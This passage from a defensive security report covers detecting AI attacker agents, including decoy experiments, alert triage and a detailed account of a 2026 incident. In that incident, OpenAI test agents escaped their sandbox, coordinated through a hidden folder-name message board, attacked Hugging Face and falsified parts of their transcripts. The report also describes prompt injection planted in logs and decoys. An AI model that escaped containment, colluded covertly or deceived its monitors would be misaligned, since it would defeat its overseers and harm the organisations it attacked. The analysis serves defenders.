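The models also found 77.6% of the real weaknesses, against 44% for the humans. So they marked traps and real weaknesses at almost the same rate, which suggests they were partly just marking more of everything. Marking a line in a questionnaire has no consequences, but touching the wrong file in a real attack might get the agent evicted.

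hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, a commentary by a security blogger, notes other limits. Each model answered in a single turn, with no tools or memory, and the questions covered only reconnaissance. The study can't tell us what an agent would do after breaking in.

Horizon3 sells software that attacks its customers' networks to find weaknesses, and the white paper encourages security executives to plant decoys widely. Its chief executive, Snehal Antani, told The Straits Times that well-placed decoys and a quick response could make AI attackers "completely obsolete". He also said that a capable attacker may recognise a decoy and that companies still need patches and access limits. The questionnaire supports these caveats more than his claim that AI attackers could become obsolete.

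In the human study, traps reduced people's chance of finding a real weakness by about 22%. Horizon3 found no reliable effect of this kind on the models, which could mark both the trap and the real weakness. A decoy may therefore reveal an agent without keeping it away from anything valuable.

### Decoys against working agents

Experiments with agents that actually attack something give better evidence, and they suggest that a decoy's position matters a great deal.

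In Ghifiardi's first test, a small AI model attacked a records system that leaked a real key on a debugging page. Decoys elsewhere in the system offered a fake key and fake internal pages. In both sessions with decoys, the model found the real key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy.

Ghifiardi then tested bait in place of the leak, running 60 sessions with another small model. All 20 sessions with the original leak ended in theft. No theft occurred in the 20 sessions where Ghifiardi closed the leak, or in the 20 where a fake key replaced the real one. The model used the fake key in 19 of those last 20 sessions, and the system cut it off.

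Closing the leak therefore prevented the theft on its own, and the decoy made it possible to identify the attacker. The result of 19 out of 20 is close to a best case, because the instructions told the model where to look. The comparison is still valuable because, without the middle group of sessions, a reader might have credited the fake key with stopping the theft.

An earlier paper, *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), presents 15 techniques that exploit weaknesses of language models, such as their limited memory. Some hide real systems, some offer bait and others trap the agent in loops. Most don't rely on planted instructions. In the paper's tests, they protected all 11 practice machines. But these machines came from hacking contests and were much simpler than a company's network, and the attacking agents had no special knowledge of how to recognise deception.

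*AgentSnare* (2026) describes a system that builds its decoy during the attack, adding fake pages that fit what the agent has already seen. Four AI models each attacked 15 vulnerable web applications defended by this system. None of the 60 model-application pairs produced a verified break-in to the real application, even with three tries each. AgentTrap, a related system that places false targets beside the real one, only reduced the attack success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%.

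With both systems, an agent that ignored the bait could still have reached the real application. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* by moving attackers to a copy of it.

Before an attack, the system has an AI model read the application's source code, list up to ten places that an attacker is likely to target, and design fake pages and credentials. During the attack, a program called a router watches each visitor. It marks a visitor as a suspect if it sees an attack pattern or a burst of requests for missing pages, and as a confirmed attacker if the visitor touches a decoy, uses a fake credential or attacks one of the predicted places. The router then sends everything from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the application with its own fake secrets.

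The researchers tested this system against Claude Opus 4.8 and against ARTEX running on a DeepSeek model. They also built 20 tasks they had not used when designing the defence.

| Attacker and tasks | Break-ins without the defence | Break-ins with it | Attacks that worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
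| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Only 31 of the 40 defended ARTEX runs in the second row were valid. Most of the other nine were invalid because ARTEX had used a forbidden web tool. None of the invalid runs that finished resulted in a break-in either.

ARTEX often developed a working attack but used it on the copy. The router usually acted early, after a median of six requests and 27 seconds on the original tasks. A harmless program that followed links through the applications was never classed as a confirmed attacker in 117 runs, though it didn't log in, search or upload files as real customers would.

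These are the best results so far for a decoy-based defence against a framework that criminals have used, but it is less clear how much the decoys contributed. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the router confirmed the attacker because it had attacked a predicted weak point in the real application. In the other 23, the router confirmed it through decoys. Roh and colleagues also didn't test the obvious alternative of blocking the attacker at the moment of confirmation.

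The decoys were most useful when the AI planner had failed to predict the vulnerable page. Of the original tasks that ARTEX had broken into, 15 also had a valid defended run, and the planner had missed the vulnerable page in six of those. The router still caught ARTEX in all six, either through a decoy or because ARTEX attacked another page the planner had predicted. In one case, this took more than 31,000 requests, all to a page that didn't exist.

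Tracking an attacker would be harder for a company than it was in the experiment, where all of an attacker's requests came through one channel and the router could always attribute them correctly. On the internet, a visitor who changes address would look like a new visitor, and ARTEX users already vary their addresses.

ARTEX also told its operator that a planted secret was genuine in 30 of 120 defended tasks, across two versions of the defence. In five of those tasks, the same report called something else a decoy.

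Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs, although it had marked 73% of the traps in Horizon3's questionnaire. Its instructions in the experiment included a warning about conveniently leaked credentials, which may explain part of the difference. A model that marks bait on a page may also still check it before relying on it in an attack, but checking a fake password usually means trying it, which raises the alarm.

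### Agents that expect decoys

Most of these attackers had either no reason to consider decoys or only a general warning to be sceptical. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly treated an attacker's ability to recognise deception as fixed, even though the attacker could improve it.

Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, showed how easily AI agents can identify decoys when told what to look for. They ran three open-weight models against 11 arrangements of real and fake services, including imitation SSH servers and industrial equipment. All the agents had the same tools and almost the same evidence, but half also received notes on how to recognise well-known decoys. The agents identified 19% of the decoys without the notes and 97% with them. Those with the notes mistook a real SSH server for a decoy in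 only one of 142 cases.

The decoys in this test were free, widely used packages with published flaws. An earlier internet scan had found 7,605 decoys from nine such packages by sending each a single packet of data, and 27% of them had not been updated for at least 31 months. The 97% figure therefore applies to off-the-shelf decoys. A decoy that a company built for itself might be much harder to recognise, but nobody has yet run the same comparison on one.

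Even without notes, the agents recognised the Cowrie SSH server in 98 of 144 cases. Palisade had modified its version of Cowrie, but some agents may still have recognised it and left before responding to a text trap, which is another reason to treat Palisade's count as a minimum.

Attackers often recognise a decoy too late to avoid detection, though. The agents in *Rouxii* identified decoys by scanning them, trying logins and studying the replies. Inside the pump company's network, the first of those contacts would have raised an alert. Recognising a decoy helps an attacker more when it is a fake file or password, which the agent can read and decide not to use. A decoy meant to keep an intruder occupied also fails once the intruder recognises it.

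Studies of people suggest that expecting decoys hinders attackers. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the Tularosa study, in which 130 professional hackers attacked networks with or without decoys, and with or without a warning about them. Those who knew that decoys might be present made less progress with more effort, even when they couldn't tell which systems were fake.

AI agents may react the same way. The security firm Tracebit repeated the Tularosa design with AI attackers, and according to hrbrmstr, a simple warning sharply reduced their success, including that of Claude Opus 4.7. In *Rouxii*, telling agents that decoys were present made them abandon 23% of their planned attacks, or 40% if they also had notes on recognising decoys. The abandoned attacks included some on real targets.

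A vague warning therefore seems to make an attacker hesitate over everything, while specific clues seem to let it avoid particular products. This gives a company a reason to announce that it uses decoys without saying which ones. Tracebit's results conflict with Horizon3's mainly over whether attackers avoid the decoys they recognise. Horizon3's models identified traps and attacked them anyway, and nobody has yet explained why the results differ.

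Text traps will probably stop working first. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that AI companies increasingly train models to resist instructions hidden in what they read, because criminals can use the same trick to hijack legitimate agents. Tracebit has tried a variant that hides text in a fake secret to trigger the attacking model's safety rules and stop the attack. Lagonsin (2026), in *Tracebit says context bombs can derail AI cyber attacks*, reports that this variant sharply reduced successful attacks by five leading models. It should be much less effective against models with weak safety rules, which ARTEX users mostly choose.

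A fake password in a sensible place should work for longer than a defence that exploits a quirk of language models, because a good imitation looks identical to a real password until somebody tries it. An agent can still suspect a decoy when details don't fit, as ARTEX did when a fake page returned the same secret for every request, so defenders will have to keep improving their decoys. An agent that already has a real password may also never need the fake one.

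The experiments support the UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice to use honeytokens for early warning. The Centre also recommends decoys as a way to waste an agent's time, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Honeyval* and *AgentSnare* both found that decoys could delay agents, and Tracebit (2026), which sells decoys, draws the same conclusion from about ten runs per model and scenario in one cloud environment. But delaying one agent does little good if its operator is running many others.

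### Attacks on the decoys themselves

A decoy has to accept input from attackers, so it can have security flaws of its own. Cordeiro and colleagues found that an agent could disable one popular decoy while basic monitoring still showed it as reachable. The decoy recorded nothing about the attack. The agent could also change the data that another decoy displayed to later visitors.

After recognising a decoy and receiving the means to attack it, agents with the notes chose to go ahead in 655 of 663 cases. The researchers had presented the work as an authorised test.

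Worse, an intruder might use the decoy to break into the machine that runs it, and from there into the rest of the network. Cordeiro and colleagues found a flaw in Cowrie that might have been a step towards this, but a second fault stopped the attack before it could reach anything. Cowrie's developers have since written fixes. Older versions have a separate flaw that lets attackers use the decoy to flood other people's systems with traffic. The pump company should keep its decoys updated, cut them off from its real systems and store no real passwords on them.

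An intruder that knows it is in a decoy can also choose what the defender sees. It could imitate another group's methods or leave tools that point to the wrong country. None of these experiments tested how well that would work, but the possibility is a reason to check evidence from a decoy against other records before blaming anyone.

False evidence is more dangerous when software acts on it automatically. Ghifiardi connected a decoy's alerts to a program that blocked the visitor's access to real records, and the first blocked request came within 303 milliseconds of the start of the decoy login. An attacker that could forge an alert could get a customer blocked, so the program accepted alerts only from the genuine decoy and rejected repeats and any more than 30 seconds old. However, it identified visitors by network address, so in an office where everyone shares one address, one infected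 laptop could get all the staff blocked.

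## How quickly were the agent intrusions of 2026 noticed, and by whom?

Experiments with decoys can show whether an agent falls for them, but not how long a working organisation takes to notice an intruder. The best evidence on that comes from several accidents in 2026, in which AI agents escaped a developer's tests and attacked real organisations.

The best-documented attack hit Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. The agents entered its systems on 11 July. Hugging Face had cut them off by 13 July, and it announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

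### From a failed test to Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. The two models that later took part in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

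Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of them, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among these. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. One of the few outside systems they could reach was Artifactory, an internal store from which they installed software packages. They found flaws in it and used them to get onto the internet.

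The agents could also communicate through Artifactory. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but they all used the same store, so one agent could leave a message for the others by creating a folder with the message as its name.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let the three researchers examine its records on its premises for six days.

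The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store material related to their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' access credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next day, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their own credentials. About 11.5 hours later, the agents ran their first command on one of those servers. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. They then collected keys to the company's cloud accounts, messaging system and private network, and downloaded four private code repositories.

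### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. The company uses language models to sort through its security records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a combination of signals, but doesn't list them or give the time of the first alert.

That alert seems to have reached people late. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. Hatagale concludes from it, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, that the software connected the signals correctly but didn't rate the result as serious enough to call the staff on duty. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* gives a similar account, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that nothing connected the signals during the attack.

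Hugging Face's statement fits the first version better. The agents did most of their work over a weekend, and the company says its repairs include a change that gets serious alerts to a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut their network access, according to noze. Hugging Face therefore took less than 58 hours to contain the intrusion, and its software must have raised the alarm earlier. This was quick compared with the other cases, but the agents had gone from their first command to administrator access in less than a quarter of that time.

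The agents left many traces. Kaspersky found that for several days Hugging Face's defences blocked attempts to make its servers fetch forbidden addresses, and that nobody followed up. The agents also used an internal machine's credentials from a machine outside the company. They registered 181 devices on the private network with a single key, which set off no alert. A defender could forbid the last two actions outright, so a rule against them would have worked however quietly the agents behaved.

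Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July. According to Hatagale, most of them achieved nothing, and only 56 involved taking data out. About 4,900 of the actions came on 9 and 10 July, before the first confirmed entry. Hugging Face couldn't have seen many of these, because the agents were still escaping from OpenAI's sandbox and taking over an outside server to use as a base.

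The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions. Like Storm-0940's failed sign-ins, these did not give defenders thousands of independent chances to notice the intruder. If a company's software classifies blocked requests as routine, it does so every time, so a thousand more don't make detection more likely.

Victims also usually know less than the figure of 17,600 suggests. According to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from the agents' own logs, which it recovered from the outside server they had used as a base. Most victims would have only their own records. Even with the agents' logs, a plain search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had scrambled much of their traffic.

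Hugging Face could see what the intruder did but not who had sent it or why. On 16 July it still didn't know which AI model was involved, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It later concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the ExploitGym tasks. This was a natural reading, since the only customer content they had opened was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related test. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company afterwards softened its wording about an answer key.

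Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, reached a different conclusion. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scoring software would check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI apparently had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

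### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI had far better records than Hugging Face, including the agents' written reasoning. It also had several warnings, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed some and failed to act on others.

The first came around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, when an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about it.

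On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something inside the research network was checking many ports, the numbered channels through which machines accept connections. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

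The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it failed on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found the unauthorised administrator account and took the system offline. They removed the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they knew of and reported the main one to the software's maker. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents got back onto the internet early the next day through a flaw the repairs had not covered.

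OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the message board at that time, or didn't grasp its importance. But the company's responders had identified the board on 27 June, so the failure was at least partly one of internal communication.

The second message board, made of folder names, began on 8 July and ran for almost 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to it. Up to 13 July, agents sent an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour. They posted working Hugging Face credentials, assigned each other tasks and warned each other against duplicating work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents using the board had joined the attack and about 60% of the messages and files concerned it.

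The agents hadn't hidden the plan very well, since many of these messages were in recognisable English. But they had put it in the folder names of a software store, where a security team has little reason to look for conversations. A single agent creating a folder is also unremarkable, so the pattern becomes clear only to somebody who looks at the contents of many folders together, or who reads the agents' reasoning from when they found the board, which included the reaction "We've found other agents!"

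OpenAI discovered the attack after a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with Artifactory at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory for a second time six days earlier. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

At first, nobody at OpenAI connected this alert with Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried that the intruder might have taken its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and they contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline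 of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Each company held half of the evidence, and they identified the attacker within a day of comparing it.

The table lists the three intrusions in this chain. The delay for Hugging Face is measured to the end of the intrusion, so the first alert came sooner than the table shows.

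| Intrusion | Date | Noticed by | Signal | Delay | Attempts beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Artifactory, first takeover | 26 June | OpenAI | Checks of many network ports | Under 28 hours to the alert, nine days to the shutdown | OpenAI doesn't say |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | Several security signals in combination | Under 58 hours to the end of the intrusion | About 4,900 actions before entry, many of them against other systems |
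| OpenAI's Artifactory, second takeover | 13 July | OpenAI | Unusual account activity | Six days to the alert | OpenAI doesn't say |

The incident in the first row had the fastest alert but the worst result. OpenAI's sensors detected the agents within about a day, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An earlier alert would not have helped, because the company decided to let the test continue.

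OpenAI has since extended a system that uses AI to read its agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. It says the extended system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack, and it gives no false-alarm rate for a system that has to watch huge numbers of agents. Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's report before it came out and had no mandate to check it.

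Developers' records can also be inaccurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated by making one command look like another. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both may be true if OpenAI keeps a separate, unaltered log, but investigators who rely on the transcripts alone could be misled.

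The outside investigators also had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, though they describe these tools as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the agents' communication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

### Other tests that reached outside organisations

The other known cases have much thinner public records. For three of them the main evidence is a pair of dates.

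| Case | Intrusion | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September | 44 to 74 days until OpenAI knew, 84 until it told the government |
| Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | Three to four months from the earliest |
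| Google's test | May | Google confirmed the incident in September | Three to five months |

Only the Medicare interval measures how long discovery took, because its dates include the month when the developer learned of the access. Anthropic's and Google's dates show when the public found out. Either company may have known for weeks by then, so their intervals are upper limits on how long discovery took.

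A target catching an intruder is also different from a developer finding the intrusion later in its own logs. Hugging Face caught the agents while they were still active, so its staff could cut them off. A developer that searches its records two months later can tell the victim what happened and help to close the route, but it can't prevent a theft that is already over. If nobody in Australia had noticed the access to the Medicare portal before OpenAI's report, then detection at the target had failed for 84 days.

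Developers are not always the first to notice an intrusion by their own agents. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI ran the agents and kept their transcripts, but Hugging Face identified an attack at least four days before OpenAI realised that it was responsible. The activity was easier to notice on Hugging Face's servers because it was clearly out of place there. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be hacking something, so OpenAI could more easily explain away further hacking.

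In a UK AI Security Institute case covering 122 runs, a human maintainer, who decides which changes go into a piece of shared software, rejected malicious code. This is the only one of these cases in which a person stopped the attack at the point of entry. There was no delay in the usual sense because the code never got in.

One maintainer's decision to reject code is weak evidence about detection rates. Maintainers reject code for many reasons, including poor quality. A rejection protects the software whatever the reason, but it counts as detection only if the maintainer recognises the attempt as hostile. Otherwise the same agent can submit an improved version to the same maintainer or try another project.

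### The intrusions that nobody has found

All these cases are known because somebody noticed the intrusion or found it in the records, so they are a poor guide to how quickly organisations usually notice agents. If agents broke into 100 companies, and 20 noticed within two days while the other 80 never did, a list of known cases would include only the 20 quick detections and make the defenders look much better than they were.

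Developers' records correct part of this bias. A developer can search the logs of its own agents and find intrusions that the victims missed, which is why a list can include delays of months. Criminals don't search their own logs to help their victims, so the long delays in the table don't show that developers' agents are harder to notice than criminals' agents.

The correction covers only intrusions by a developer's own agents, and only those that the developer looks for, recognises and makes public. OpenAI reviewed millions of past agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that has had no such incident may not have looked as hard.

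A few known cases occurred outside developers' tests. On 10 May 2026, the security firm Sysdig observed an attacker exploit a flaw in a publicly accessible programming notebook. An AI agent then led the rest of the intrusion, which used 11 network addresses and copied a database less than an hour after the break-in. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes this as apparently the first such case in a live attack, though GTG-1002's campaign the previous September was arguably earlier. Sysdig's case has the same bias as the others, since we know of it because a security firm was watching.

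Nobody can calculate an average detection delay for agents used by criminals, because there is no count of the attacks behind CISA's November alert and no estimate of how many others went unnoticed.

The tests also differ from crime in ways that could affect how easily an intruder is noticed. OpenAI's agents produced a lot of activity because there were hundreds of them and they were unusually persistent. They mostly tried to conceal their actions from the scoring software, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. A spy with the same tools would have more reason to avoid being noticed by the target.

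The agents did little damage that would have attracted attention. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It sent potentially destructive cloud commands only in a trial mode that changes nothing. Criminals who encrypt a company's files for ransom, by contrast, announce themselves, so their victims always find out eventually, though usually too late. At OpenAI, the agents accidentally caused an outage, which led responders to the compromised system.

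Hugging Face was also a well-equipped victim, since it builds AI tools and already used language models to review its security records. The pump company has 300 staff, a supplier portal that nobody monitors and perhaps nobody on duty at the weekend. If agents spent a weekend in its network, we should not expect the company to remove them by Monday afternoon.

Defenders can get better measurements without waiting for more accidents. Hatagale suggests that they replay the recorded Hugging Face attack against their own sensors in a test environment and note which of the 17,600 actions first triggers an alert. They should also run ordinary work through the same sensors to see whether it triggers alerts too. This test would give a company its own detection delay, measured in actions rather than hours. It would still cover only one campaign, and a company that tuned its sensors to that recording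 might end up with a signature that matches only that attack.

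## Can defenders read the alerts and act in time?

Lohn's model leaves out the time between detecting an attacker and removing it, when defenders have to read the alerts and decide what to disconnect. Hugging Face and OpenAI both lost time at this stage in the summer of 2026, after their software had detected something.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Almost everything that happens on a network is innocent, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates this with a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are ill, but 9,999 healthy people also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring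 how rare the disease is and so greatly overestimating that chance.

Axelsson then imagines a small office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers record a million events a day. Two intrusions leave ten records each, so 20 of the million events are hostile. A detector that flags 90% of hostile events and 0.1% of harmless ones would raise 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The table shows how these numbers change when the detector improves, or when an agent makes 20,000 hostile attempts in a day.

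| Hostile events per million | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 90% | 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 20 | 90% | 0.001% | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 20,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 95% |

When attacks are rare, each tenfold cut in false alarms makes an alert much more likely to be real, while even a perfect detection rate makes little difference. Axelsson assumed that a security officer could cope if about half the alarms were false, and thought even this was generous. Studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would have lost faith in the equipment at that rate.

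He also doubted that attacks would ever become common enough for most alerts to be real. The last row shows that a noisy agent can make them that common within a day. An analyst who opens an alert at random will then almost certainly find a real attack, but there are about 19,000 alerts. At five minutes each, they would take about 200 analysts a full working day.

### Grouping alerts into campaigns

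Defenders can avoid both problems by grouping related alerts. Suppose the 1,000 false alarms fall at random across the pump company's 300 staff accounts, about three per account per day, and each of the two intruders uses one account. Each intruder then adds about nine alerts to that account's usual three. If the company investigates only accounts with ten or more alerts in a day, it catches each intruder about 93% of the time and investigates about seven innocent accounts every ten days. The team reviews two or three accounts a day instead of 1,018 alerts, and most of those accounts have an intruder.

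Results improve in this example, with the same detector, because an intruder's alerts cluster and random false alarms don't. Real false alarms cluster too. A faulty backup program, for example, can set off the same alert 500 times on one account, so a company would do worse than these figures suggest. An intruder can also spread its work over many accounts and addresses. Grouping by account alone would then fail, and the software would have to connect the alerts in another way, such as by a machine the activity passed through or the order in which one access led to the next.

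Grouping alerts matters just as much when an agent is noisy. To evict the agent, the company needs to know where it got in, which accounts it took over and which machines it can still reach. Judging 18,000 alerts one by one establishes only that each is hostile. The noisy agent's alerts can also hide the 18 alerts from a quieter intruder active on the same day. Once the software groups the noisy agent's alerts into one case, the other intruder's alerts become visible again.

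But waiting for a group of alerts to form takes time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses the dilemma of a defender who faces few hackers among many honest users. Acting on every alarm is expensive because most are false, and ignoring alarms makes the system useless, so the paper proposes policies that set a waiting time. Waiting is reasonable against an intruder who works for days, but if an agent can steal data in five minutes, a company that waits for ten alerts needs them to arrive well within that time. They probably will if the agent is noisy.

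### Alerts that nobody reads

A security operations centre receives an average of 4,484 alerts a day, and 67% go unreviewed because analysts have too much to do. Mittelsteadt and colleagues repeat these figures, as does *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025), which attributes them to a global study. Neither paper gives the number or size of the centres that took part. The second paper came out in May 2025, so the figures predate ARTEX by at least a year. They suggest that analysts were overloaded before agents became common.

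Both papers also give a figure of 99% false alarms, which calls for more caution. Mittelsteadt and colleagues trace it to a 2022 qualitative study by Alahmadi and others of analysts' views of their alarms. The figure describes some workplaces, and an average could be much lower. Mohsin and colleagues elsewhere put false positives at up to 80%, and the defenders in their own exercise started with a false-positive rate of 70%.

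Part of the disagreement may come from what people count as false. If the pump company's own administrator runs a network scan, the alert is correct, but there is nothing to investigate. An analyst who sees 50 such alerts a week may call them all false, while the software's maker would call them accurate.

Recent figures on attackers suggest the load is growing. CrowdStrike recorded three times as many intrusions involving AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first, according to the Russian technology news report *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026). It also estimates that an agent can issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with a few dozen for a person. If one command in ten set off an alert, a single agent working around the clock would produce 3,600 alerts a day, almost doubling the average centre's load.

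Waves of attacks on newly published flaws add to the alerts analysts must handle. The Straits Times reported that Cloudflare saw hacking attempts rise into the millions after serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, were disclosed on 21 October. It isn't clear whether AI agents made those attempts, but analysts have to deal with the alerts either way.

### AI triage

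Older triage software follows fixed rules, such as isolating any machine that matches a known signature. Language models can also read an unfamiliar alert, look up related records and write a summary for the analyst. Security companies now sell such tools widely and report large savings, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues found few independent evaluations in working security centres.

In a benchmark by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, analysts with AI assistance finished investigations 45–61% faster than analysts without it, and more accurately. If each alert took that much less time, a security operations centre that used to review 33% of its alerts could review 60–85%. That would be a big improvement on an ordinary day, but it would make little difference on a day with 19,000 extra alerts unless the AI also grouped them.

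Mohsin and colleagues tested an assistant called CyberAlly under more realistic conditions. They simulated a port's computer systems, with 55 virtual machines running its offices, public services and equipment. Teams of four attackers and ten defenders fought over the depth sensors that guide ships, a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and the driverless trains that bring it. CyberAlly, a language model trained on two years of simulated incidents, sorted alerts, gathered evidence and suggested responses in the defenders' chat channel.

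At first, the defenders checked everything CyberAlly flagged. As they came to trust it, they let it handle routine alerts and some responses on its own. The share of false alerts fell from 70% to 35%, and investigations took one hour instead of three. In the attacks on the loading system and a web server, the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, largely because CyberAlly could isolate machines and block addresses itself. The defenders sometimes had to reverse unintended blocks.

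Cutting false alerts from 70% to 35% of the total means removing more than three-quarters of them, if the assistant keeps every true alert. Out of 100 alerts, it would remove 54 of the 70 false ones, leaving analysts 46 to read. But the paper reports only that misclassifications were rare, and doesn't count the real attacks that CyberAlly dismissed. The evidence also comes from a case study with human attackers, so the drop from eight hours to 90 minutes may partly reflect defenders improving with practice.

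### Mistakes and hostile text

A triage system can make a serious mistake by labelling a real attack harmless, because analysts then stop looking. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that a system could learn to reduce the number of alerts, which is easy to measure, and miss more attacks as a result. Language models can also invent facts or classify the same evidence differently on different occasions.

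These mistakes matter more if they affect all the alerts from one intrusion. Suppose an assistant dismisses 95% of false alerts and 5% of true ones. Axelsson's office would go from 1,018 alerts a day to about 67, of which 17 would be real. If the mistakes were independent, the assistant would almost never dismiss all nine alerts from one intrusion. But if it mistakes an intruder's work for routine maintenance in one alert, it will probably make the same mistake with the other eight.

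Analysts can catch some of these errors by reading the assistant's explanation, which commercial tools increasingly provide. But a model also generates the explanation, which may not match how the system reached its answer. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research in which badly designed explanations gave analysts false confidence and could make their decisions worse.

An attacker can also try to cause the mistake by planting instructions for the defender's language model in the logs, much as Palisade planted them in its decoy for attackers' agents. This is possible because logs contain text that outsiders choose, such as file and program names. The underlying weakness is that the model fails to keep its own instructions separate from the material it examines, which Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*.

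Defenders can limit the damage by letting the model request only actions from a short approved list, so that hostile text can't make it delete a server. This protection is weaker when the attacker wants the model to do nothing, because every triage system must be able to dismiss alerts. A company can partly make up for this by keeping some rules that don't use a language model. For example, if the supplier portal connects to the directory server, a simple rule can send the alert straight to a person, regardless of the model's output.

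### How long attackers take

Security firms measure attackers' speed from several starting points. CrowdStrike (2026) tracks breakout time, the time intruders take to move from the first machine they enter to another one. The average was 1 hour 58 minutes in 2018. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) uses the same research to give a figure for the speed of theft, and *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* collects speed figures from Amazon and Palo Alto Networks.

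| What the attackers did | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
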